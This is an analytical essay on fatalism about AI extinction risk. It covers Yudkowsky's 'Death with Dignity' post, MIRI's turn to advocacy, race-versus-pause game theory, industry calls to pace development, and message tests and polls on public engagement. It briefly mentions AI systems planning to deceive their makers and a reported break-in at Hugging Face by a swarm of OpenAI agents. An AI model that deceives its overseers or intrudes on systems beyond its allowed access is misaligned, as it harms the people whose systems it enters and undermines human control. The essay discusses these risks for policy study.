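On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on the forum LessWrong that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to work out how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend (the alignment problem), or even try very hard. He argued that since survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

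His reasons were partly about politics and business. Yudkowsky expected that if researchers found signs that a new AI system was planning to deceive its makers, the managers would ask what they could do about it, learn that nobody knew how to build a system that wouldn't, and carry on because their rivals were close behind. He thought that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world about a year later.

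Yudkowsky measured dignity in log-odds of humanity's survival, so a project could earn some by improving the odds, even if they stayed close to zero. He hoped people would find dignity easier to work towards than survival itself, which he thought they probably wouldn't achieve. When an imaginary questioner asked whether dignity meant accepting death and giving up a hopeless battle, he answered "Don't be ridiculous", because giving up wouldn't improve the odds.

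Yudkowsky also warned against desperate schemes. Someone who thinks we are doomed unless a far-fetched plan works may decide to act as if it will work. He thought people who do this once tend to do it again whenever they meet another unpleasant fact, until they are making plans for a world that doesn't exist. Their schemes also tend to do harm. He ruled out lying to the public and breaking ordinary moral rules because doing so wouldn't save the world, and because people would need to be able to trust each other if a real chance of survival appeared.

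Because of the date, readers argued about how much of this was a joke. A colleague at MIRI explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that only the title and the last answer were jokes. MIRI hadn't decided to give up, and its researchers didn't all share Yudkowsky's forecast. In a survey a year earlier, five of them put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

Yudkowsky was therefore nearly a fatalist, but he thought good work would still help a tiny bit. His pessimism seems to have affected his effort. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, had partly burned himself out, and was now taking some time off and trying a little less hard. This roughly fits the log-odds arithmetic, in which effort matters most near even chances, but exhaustion would have slowed him down anyway.

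### Readers who lost heart and readers who didn't

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, replied within days in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). For the sake of argument, he accepted both the forecast and the goal of improving the log-odds. But he disliked the slogan, which reminded him of terminally ill people accepting death, and found it "demotivating and depressing". He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly does this by working out which unlikely cards could still win the game and preparing in case one turns up. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a better attitude.

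Several commenters objected that card players can work out their outs, but nobody has a list of the ways to survive superintelligence. Someone might mistake a bad plan for the only chance and ruin a better one they didn't know about. Ladish agreed that this was a legitimate worry but was more concerned that people would stop looking for good plans at all. He had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation "had taken a hit" from hearing Yudkowsky constantly say that every plan would fail. Ladish didn't know how common this was.

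A single second-hand report is weak evidence, but this one fits Bandura's theory. The researcher already worked on the danger full-time, and hearing that the work was useless was what hurt.

Among other readers of Yudkowsky's post, one said it had brought them to tears and asked for advice on coping. Another said it had helped convince them that nobody knew what to do, so they had decided to work on alignment themselves. A third found the thought of dying soon more motivating than their well-paid job, and was inclined to look for ways to prevent a catastrophe unless the chance of success was literally zero, "in which case I'll probably go into art or something". We don't know what any of them did next.

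*Success without dignity* used Yudkowsky's own reasoning to reach a more cheerful conclusion. A little extra effort is most valuable when the future could still go many different ways. The piece argued that this is our situation, and that the people predicting near-certain doom hadn't proved otherwise. On this view, Yudkowsky's forecast is wrong, and changing his slogan wouldn't correct it.

Distress about AI clearly continued after 2022. The posts that later linked to Ladish's include a quick guide to confronting doom from the same month, a compilation of mental health resources from 2023 and a collection of ways to confront doom from 2025. But miserable people can still work hard, and people can burn out because they think everything depends on them, which is nearly the opposite of fatalism.

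No published survey seems to have counted the people who left AI safety because they had lost hope.

### From research to a campaign

MIRI had been losing faith in its own research for years. According to its 2024 strategy update, Soares had said as early as December 2020 that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI now made public communication and policy its top priority. In a newsletter, MIRI (2024) said it had become increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. A year later, MIRI (2025) said it had changed course as trends in the field pointed increasingly towards disaster.

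MIRI's leaders had become less confident in what research could achieve and more confident in what a treaty could achieve, and they shifted their effort accordingly.

*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an August article in The Atlantic, described people like Soares as edging towards "a sort of fatalism". Soares told Wong that "we've run out of time" to develop good enough technical safeguards. But he also said that he now spent more of his time raising awareness than doing research. He compared talking about the companies' safety measures to talking about seat belts in a car heading for a cliff, which implies that he still wanted the companies to stop.

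WBHM's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* similarly reports that Soares and a colleague "have given up on alignment" and written a book begging humanity to stop. That book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller. Soares promoted it by arguing, in Bateman and Soares (2025), *Will AI Kill Us All?*, that the United States, China and other countries should join forces to prevent superintelligence. He was still giving interviews about it in 2026, including one for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*

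Soares is a fatalist about one way of preventing the disaster, but he is still trying to prevent it. Bendell, by contrast, gave up on preventing collapse and turned to reducing the suffering it would cause.

Soares and Yudkowsky show that someone can expect extinction and keep working against it for years, but their examples are weak evidence of how common this is. We have heard of Soares because he wrote a book, while a researcher who gave up and changed careers would probably go unnoticed. Leaders also have salaries, colleagues and reputations that keep them going, which a student deciding whether to enter the field doesn't have.

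A better study would survey several hundred researchers and volunteers on their p(doom) and how much they think their work can change it. It would follow up with them three years later, including those who had left. If the pessimists had left more often, it could also show whether a high p(doom) or doubt that their work could change it better predicted who left.

### "Someone will build it anyway"

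A person can also be fatalistic about a technology without expecting a bad outcome. They might think, for example, that nobody can stop advanced AI, so they may as well build it first, or at least not waste time trying to regulate it.

Yudkowsky despaired partly because he thought that if one company stopped, another would carry on. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, draws a different conclusion from a similar belief. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and he sees this as a reason to build it carefully. Fatalism about a technology can therefore lead to a lot of activity, some of which may bring the danger closer.

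AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) complains that many leading proponents of AI treat superintelligence as inevitable. Its first example is OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that his company is confident it knows how to build AGI. But a company can know how to build something that the law forbids, so his statement is weak evidence that he thinks nobody could stop AGI.

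There is more evidence from the US Senate. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses often put forward and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead its development to protect American values.

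William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Altman contrasted giving society time to get used to AI with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. This contrast left out the option of not building it. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the AI boom to a gold rush.

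Dally was talking about algorithms that companies and universities have already published. Nobody can take those back, but that doesn't mean nobody can limit the next generation of systems, which needs enormous amounts of computing power. Leach also points out that the industry described AI as unstoppable while warning that strict rules would hold it back, and these two claims contradict each other.

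Blumenthal's remark predicted what other people would do, so it expresses the belief that others will not act. He also complained that this gold rush had too few law enforcers, which sounds more like a request for regulation than a reason to avoid it. Leach concludes that the belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out slowing AI down. That may be right, but the study relies on representative quotations, which can't show what the senators would have done if they had thought a pause was possible.

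"Someone will build it anyway" is only a good reason to carry on if others would build it just as soon and just as dangerously. The usual example is China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies kept each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. These estimates are rough, and limits on American computing power would reduce the American lead. Still, they make it doubtful that China would go just as fast whatever America did.

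### Would a country gain by stopping?

People who argue that no country will ever stop usually reason that if China races, the United States has to race to avoid falling behind, and if China stops, the United States can win by racing. They conclude that the United States should race either way, and that the same goes for China.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to show that this doesn't follow if losing control of AI would be bad enough. Two countries each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If the winner keeps control of its AI, the outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, where W is the winner's advantage. A winner that raced has a chance r of losing control, in which case both countries suffer a loss of C. A country that races is faster than one that pauses, and σ measures how uncertain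 the result is.

Roussel and colleagues set r at 15%, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), their formulas give these chances:

| Choices | Chance that country A gets there first | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |
| A races, B pauses | 82% | 12% |
| A pauses, B races | 18% | 12% |
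| Both race | 50% | 15% |

If B pauses, A can improve its chance of winning by racing, but only by creating a 12% risk of catastrophe. If B races, A gives up most of its chance of winning by pausing, and the risk only falls from 15% to 12%. Writing q for a country's chance of losing when both make the same choice, it should pause under these conditions:

- If the other country pauses: C ≥ (W/r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1
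- Even if the other country races: C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) × q − 1

In the example, the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. A country that thinks catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good should race whatever the other does, as the usual argument holds. If it thinks catastrophe is more than 8.9 times as bad, it should pause whatever the other does. Between the thresholds, each country should do what the other does, so it is stable for both to pause or for both to race. A government in this range that expects its rival to race will race too. If its rival reasons the same way, both expectations come true, and the belief that others will never agree is part of what prevents an agreement.

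(If one country is well ahead, a fourth case can arise, in which the leader pauses and the country behind keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.)

Putting other risks into the same formulas shows what pessimism does in this model.

| Risk from racing | C needed to pause if the other pauses | C needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

A higher risk makes a joint pause easier to justify and a lone pause harder to justify, much as with the eleven exposures to a virus. But here the lone pause becomes harder to justify largely because of an assumption in the model that a country taking bigger risks also moves faster.

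The model's most generous assumption is that, after a joint pause, one of the countries still builds superintelligence but with no chance of losing control of it. Yudkowsky would not accept that. The model also leaves out cheating, domestic politics, third countries and the possibility that the loser builds its own superintelligence later. Roussel and colleagues discuss most of these limits. Their preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

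Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as a more serious harm, citing open letters, opinion polls and new AI safety institutes. This is the weakest part of the paper, because a government can open a safety institute and still care more about beating its rival. They concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. But in their model, whether a moratorium is possible depends on what governments fear and what they expect of each other, and both can change. Anyone who calls a moratorium impossible is therefore making a claim about those fears and expectations.

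### Insiders who ask for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone can understand or control it. Since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" development of the most advanced AI.

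The signatories covered in ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) asked as a group for the ability to slow down, in case it proves necessary, so the headline slightly overstates their request. Some wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world is in a deadly race that no one is willing to leave on their own, and that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down".

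Gao believes, as Yudkowsky did in 2022, that no company will save the world by stopping on its own. People who believe this don't have to despair or join the race, because they can demand an agreement that binds everyone. The letter is good evidence that alarmed people sometimes do this. But signing is easy, particularly when the signatory's chief executive has signed too, and most of the signatories presumably went back to building AI. People who thought the situation was hopeless would have had little reason to sign.

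By September, Amodei was arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wanted independent evaluators inside the companies, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually agreements with China. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and wrote that the size of the risk depends on what people do.

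Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check this, because only Anthropic knew the original date, and that the essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. This is a reasonable complaint about a voluntary delay. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains why such delays tend to be short. Each week that a company holds back, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to go first even if all would prefer to slow down.

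Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) quotes this and disagrees. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China insisted on racing, he would want American companies to resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

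In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, asks Dario Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if everyone who matters joined it. If he would, the obstacle is that he expects others to refuse, and a treaty that China had signed and could not secretly break ought to change his mind. If he wouldn't, he opposes pausing even when it is feasible, and Mowshowitz thinks he should say so.

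## Does talk of AI extinction make the public disengage?

Only a tiny part of the public works on AI or campaigns against it. Everyone else hears about extinction from headlines, interviews and adverts. Some critics say that this talk of extinction numbs people, and others say that it inflames them, two complaints that are hard to reconcile.

*AI and the power of narratives*, published by JRF, a British charity that works mainly on poverty, argues that stories in which AI either saves or ends the world leave most people "afraid and feeling powerless". *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, also starts from the observation that many people fear an AI catastrophe but don't think they can do anything about it.

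The second complaint usually comes from people who think the danger is exaggerated. The investor David Sacks talks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as if frightening people about AI were an organised business, and the writer Cal Newport complains of "doom trolling". Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, criticised doom talk after an attack on the home of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI would benefit from a calmer public, but Lehane could still be right.

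Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco early on 10 April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to the first man, for shooting at the house.

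If talk of extinction discourages people, those who hear it should do less about AI than those who don't, and if it provokes them, they should do more. It could also discourage some people and provoke others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people hear a warning, ten thousand of them become discouraged and one turns violent. A survey of a few thousand people would almost certainly miss the violent one, and the news would never cover the ten thousand. An attack is therefore very weak evidence of how the public reacts.

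Still, violence differs from resignation, because anyone who attacks an AI company to prevent extinction must think that people can change the outcome, though they may have given up on lawful ways of doing so. People can also be hostile to AI executives without believing that AI will cause extinction. According to Transformer, people who follow AI closely were quick to condemn the attack, while many outsiders on Reddit and Instagram joked about it or cheered.

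### Extinction comes last in two message tests

Two organisations have tested which warnings about AI make people want to act, and extinction came last both times.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the American test. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand regulation of AI. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the researchers showed 1,063 Americans a total of 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

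Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran the British test as a randomised trial. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, its article for the American news site Truthout, reports that it tested 11 arguments on 3,467 people. A forum post by a tech founder new to AI safety, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, gives some of the scores. Environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

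| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Place and date | United States, October 2025 | Britain, March 2026 |
| People | 1,063 | 3,467 |
| What they did | Picked the most and least compelling of four messages, 15 times | Read about AI harms, then said how willing they were to act |
| Best theme | Jobs | Environmental harm |
| Extinction | Last of 6 themes | Last of 11 arguments |

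The tests gave similar results for messages about extinction but for little else. Messages about jobs came first in the American test but well behind messages about the environment in the British one. The American test had no messages about the environment, so we can't tell whether they would have come first there too.

One reason may be that people are poor judges of what would move them to act. In the American test, people compared messages and said which they found compelling, while in the British one they read about a harm and then reported their willingness to act. Social Change Lab notes that job losses are the harm people mention most often without prompting, yet reading about them did less to make people willing to act. Similarly, people in the American focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them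 to retrain.

Extinction's last place in both is therefore more impressive. But each American theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could lower its score considerably. This happened with mental health, because of a message about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real. People picked the theme's other two messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling.

### Last place doesn't mean that a message backfired

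Ranking messages against each other doesn't show whether talk of extinction makes people disengage, because that requires comparing it with saying nothing.

Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition without reading anything, and 30% sign after reading about jobs. If 15% sign after reading about extinction, the extinction message does worse than the jobs message but still raises the number of signatures by half. If only 5% sign, it also does worse than the jobs message, but it has halved the number of signatures. We can only distinguish these cases by including a group that reads nothing or reads about something unrelated.

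The American test had no such group. Everyone compared messages with other messages, so the result would be the same whether all 18 messages encouraged people or put them off.

The British result is harder to interpret because the forum post gives no score for people who read no argument. If zero is those people's willingness to act, then a score of 14 means that reading about extinction made people slightly more willing. If zero stands for something else, the argument might have had no effect or made people less willing. The score doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act, or that extinction motivated people a seventh as much as the environment did.

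More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. Signing is better evidence than a stated intention, but the figure combines people who read about different harms, and some of them would probably have signed anyway.

As described, neither test asked people whether they thought it was too late to do anything about AI. So even if the extinction messages discouraged people, we wouldn't know whether they had become fatalistic, found the messages silly or lost interest.

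Both organisations hoped to find messages that campaigners could use. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors pay for projects, Social Change Lab said its research would help AI safety campaigners turn public concern into action. It also works on climate protest and has received money from the Climate Emergency Fund, so the environmental result suits its interests. But according to the forum post, it registered the trial in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Trippenbach and colleagues present their test as confirming a strategy they had already drawn from psychology and earlier polling. They believe the extinction risk is real, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail.

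### Are people hopeless, or just unconvinced?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction messages do badly. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, so they reject such messages. They underestimate exponential growth, so the idea of AI improving itself very quickly feels unrealistic. And they find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to anything they have experienced.

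None of these reasons is fatalism, because in each case the reader either doesn't take in the threat or doesn't believe it, which makes them more like a climate denier than a doomer.

The forum post lists three barriers from the same paper but describes the third as the lack of anyone to rescue, whereas the paper's third barrier is about personal experience. The post also adds that a story in which everyone dies "leaves people feeling powerless". A reader who saw only the post would think that researchers had attributed the failure of extinction messages to powerlessness, when they had mostly attributed it to disbelief and avoidance.

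The three reasons are also partly guesswork, since the test measured which messages people preferred, not why. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge two awkward cases. People in the AI safety community were themselves "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", which the researchers explain by saying that these people are unusual. And *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, changed public opinion. The researchers argue that its viewers could picture a nuclear war because they had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

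If that explanation is right, extinction messages might work better once people have seen AI do something frightening. Both tests took place before July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the results may already be out of date.

The paper also uses internet search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides. The data show that few people were looking into the subject, but they don't separate people who have given up on AI from people who have never thought about it, since neither group would search for it.

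The second kind of person is probably much more common. In Seismic's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. 80,000 Hours argues that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet see the issue as extremely important. Most people were never engaged in the campaign against AI extinction, so they can't have disengaged from it. Fiske found much the same about nuclear war in the 1980s.

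### A march and a petition

The forum post also compares two real campaigns. In February 2026, PauseAI held its biggest protest so far, in London, with about 300 people. Around the same time, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The author thinks this confirms the result of the British trial.

The comparison is weak, because signing a petition takes a minute and marching through London takes most of a day. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* also reports that PauseAI organised the march with a new group called Pull the Plug, and that people came with concerns about jobs, art, democracy and human dignity. Since many of the marchers came for reasons other than extinction, the turnout doesn't show how many people an extinction message brings out. Turnout had also grown quickly, from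 only a few dozen people at a PauseAI protest the previous summer.

Opposition to data centres is much larger. In a Gallup poll cited by Truthout, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. Seattle adopted a moratorium on data centres after residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails.

But a campaign against a data centre differs from a campaign against extinction in its goal as well as its message. As Social Change Lab points out, every data centre needs planning permission and a water permit, and local officials can refuse them. People who sign a petition against one know who will decide, and may find out within months whether it worked. An international treaty to prevent extinction would need several governments to agree, probably after years of talks. On Bandura's theory, we would expect more people to join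 the data centre campaign even if they thought extinction was the worse danger.

Researchers could separate the effects of the message and the demand by varying them independently. Some people would read about extinction and others about water use, and half of each group would get a petition to their local council and half a petition for a global treaty. If the extinction message made people disengage only when it came with the treaty petition, the problem would be the demand.

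One campaign suggests that the audience also matters. According to the forum post, the group ControlAI, with three full-time staff, used warnings of catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. The message may have worked better on parliamentarians because they can act on the risk in ways the public can't. Some may also have agreed before ControlAI contacted them.

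### Do warnings raise concern and support?

Other studies measure how warnings affect people's opinions. By this measure, talk of extinction looks more effective, though changing opinions is only part of getting people to act.

The largest experiments are by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), who tested stories about existential risk on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The stories made people more concerned about a catastrophe without making them less concerned about more immediate harms, according to the summary in *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. If warnings of extinction numbed people to everything about AI, we would expect concern about the immediate harms to fall. But a fatalist may be extremely concerned, so a rise in concern doesn't rule out a rise in fatalism.

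In a pilot study by Wilson, people spent about three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence. About four in five then said they were more concerned about the risk, and about as many said they were more supportive of federal regulation. This is weaker evidence, because asking people whether an article has changed their minds invites them to say yes. A comparison with people who hadn't read it would be more convincing.

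*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who came to hear Nate Soares, who helped run the survey, speak at Harvard one evening in March 2026. Soares presented the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for 13 minutes. He then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at the university, for about 35 minutes, and took more questions from the audience. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event.

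| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Average estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

Most people didn't change their estimate, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

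Survey respondents estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", so someone could answer 90% and still think a treaty would prevent the disaster. The answers about priority suggest that many in the audience thought something could help, since a fatalist would see little point in prioritizing the risk. On this evidence, Soares made people more alarmed but not more fatalistic.

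But these people had chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction, and nearly all of them already wanted action. Nobody surveyed a similar group who hadn't heard the talk. Forty people answered only the first survey, and anyone who was put off and left early would be among them. Soares also has an interest in showing that his talks work. The survey didn't ask what people intended to do, so we don't know whether anyone who strongly agreed went on to write to a politician.

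Support for the statement about a global priority varies widely between groups. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with it in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter controls on AI. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed.

*Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) found, using a nationally representative survey from 2023, that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning advanced systems. If fear usually led to resignation, we would expect the most worried people to support such measures less. The Sentience Institute, which studies the moral status of animals and AI systems, ran the survey and has less at stake in this question than the campaigners do.

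People who trusted the government were also more likely to favour regulation. Support may depend partly on whether people expect the rules to work, though people who trust the government may just like government action in general. The study only shows which attitudes go together, and its result for the whole population could easily miss a small group of frightened people who had given up. It also describes opinion in 2023, before most people had used AI agents or heard of them breaking into computer systems.

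### How worried is the public?

Talk of extinction can have made many people fatalistic only if many people believe the threat is real, and estimates of how many do depend heavily on the question asked.

Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, without giving them a list. Far fewer mentioned AI (9%) than climate change (58%), nuclear weapons (42%) or pandemics (37%). Polls that mention AI in the question get much higher figures. Wilson cites one in which 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, and a YouGov poll in which 44% thought extinction caused by AI was very or somewhat likely.

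Many of those people don't seem very worried. The research that produced the 22% figure also found that 72% of adults said they worried little or not at all about AI risks. People who say yes to a pollster about extinction are more likely to have given it little thought than to have calmly accepted doom, much as someone might agree that an asteroid could hit the Earth without thinking about it further.

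In an American study, *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Guingrich and Graziano found that most people disagreed with statements such as the claim that AI will take over the world, and were more optimistic. Lonelier and more neurotic people tended to view AI's effects more negatively. So loneliness, like distrust of government, could make a person both more pessimistic and less likely to join a campaign.

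Sources also disagree about the trend. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI is holding steady at around 60% in various polls. According to the forum post, it fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even as talk of extinction increased. If that were true, it would suggest that campaigning had been ineffective or counterproductive.

Both claims cite the Seismic Foundation, but the claim that concern fell is weak. Seismic's five-country survey took place in June 2025, and a single survey can't show a change over two years. The 67% therefore probably comes from an earlier poll, which may have asked a different question or different people. Two of the people who wrote that concern was steady work for Seismic, and they would presumably have known if Seismic had found that concern had halved.

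The steady 60% also warrants some caution, because it comes from several polls rather than one repeated question. Other surveys mentioned in the same paper found that concern about AI's harms had fallen or cautious optimism had grown. So there is no good evidence that fear of losing control had collapsed or surged by late 2025.

### New volunteers in the summer of 2026

Volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI have since provided a rough test of whether talk of extinction makes people disengage. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face break-in. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PauseAI had 681 sign-ups that week, more than 13 times the weekly number before the summer.

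At least several hundred people volunteered for PauseAI after Coxon warned that everyone may be dead by 2030. This is some evidence against the idea that such bleak messages only numb people. But PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which would have attracted some volunteers anyway. The figures come from PauseAI, and we don't know how many of the new volunteers ever did anything. They also don't count people who lost hope after hearing Coxon.

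Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, evidently felt the pull of fatalism about AI but still took action. She joined Pull the Plug after a summer of growing alarm, and with three other members she disrupted a tech industry dinner in London where a senior Nvidia executive was speaking. It was her first direct action, and she said she wanted to show people that they didn't have to feel powerless. "It's easy to fall into a spiral that it's too late," she said, and she found that protesting helped.

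Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, became more hopeful as the news got worse. He said the surge in interest made him think that "we could actually survive this situation". He already expected a catastrophe, so the summer's incidents barely changed his view of the threat, but they gave him reason to think that other people might finally act.

### The question pollsters haven't asked

No published poll seems to have tested whether people who think it is too late to control or stop advanced AI support regulation less. In *UK AI Compass Report*, a study of British attitudes based on a survey of 2,911 adults, Daniel Stone complains that polling on AI tends to stop at whether people are excited or afraid. Neither answer shows whether someone is a fatalist.

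Seismic's research comes nearest to showing public fatalism about AI. Its respondents described AI as something that happens to them, and 42% thought AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they do. But people can feel they have no say over a technology without thinking that nobody can control it. Someone who feels ignored by AI companies may be more eager for the government to step in.

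In a Gallup poll from October 2025, cited in *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. So at most 20% could have rejected such rules out of a fatalistic belief that they were useless, and many of the 20% presumably had other reasons, such as wanting faster progress. The poll doesn't measure how many people are fatalists, since someone can think that it's too late and still tell a pollster that they would like some rules.

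A better poll would ask people how likely a catastrophe is if companies carry on as they are, and how likely it is if the leading countries agree to stop. The pollster could then compare people who give a high answer to both questions with people who give a high answer only to the first, on their support for regulation and on whether they had signed a petition or contacted a politician in the past year.

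The poll would have to be large. If about one person in ten is a fatalist, as in the American climate polls, a sample of 1,000 would include only about 100 fatalists. With support for regulation near 80%, a poll that size could reliably detect a difference in support between fatalists and everyone else only if it was at least about 12 percentage points. A poll of 5,000 could detect a difference of about five points.
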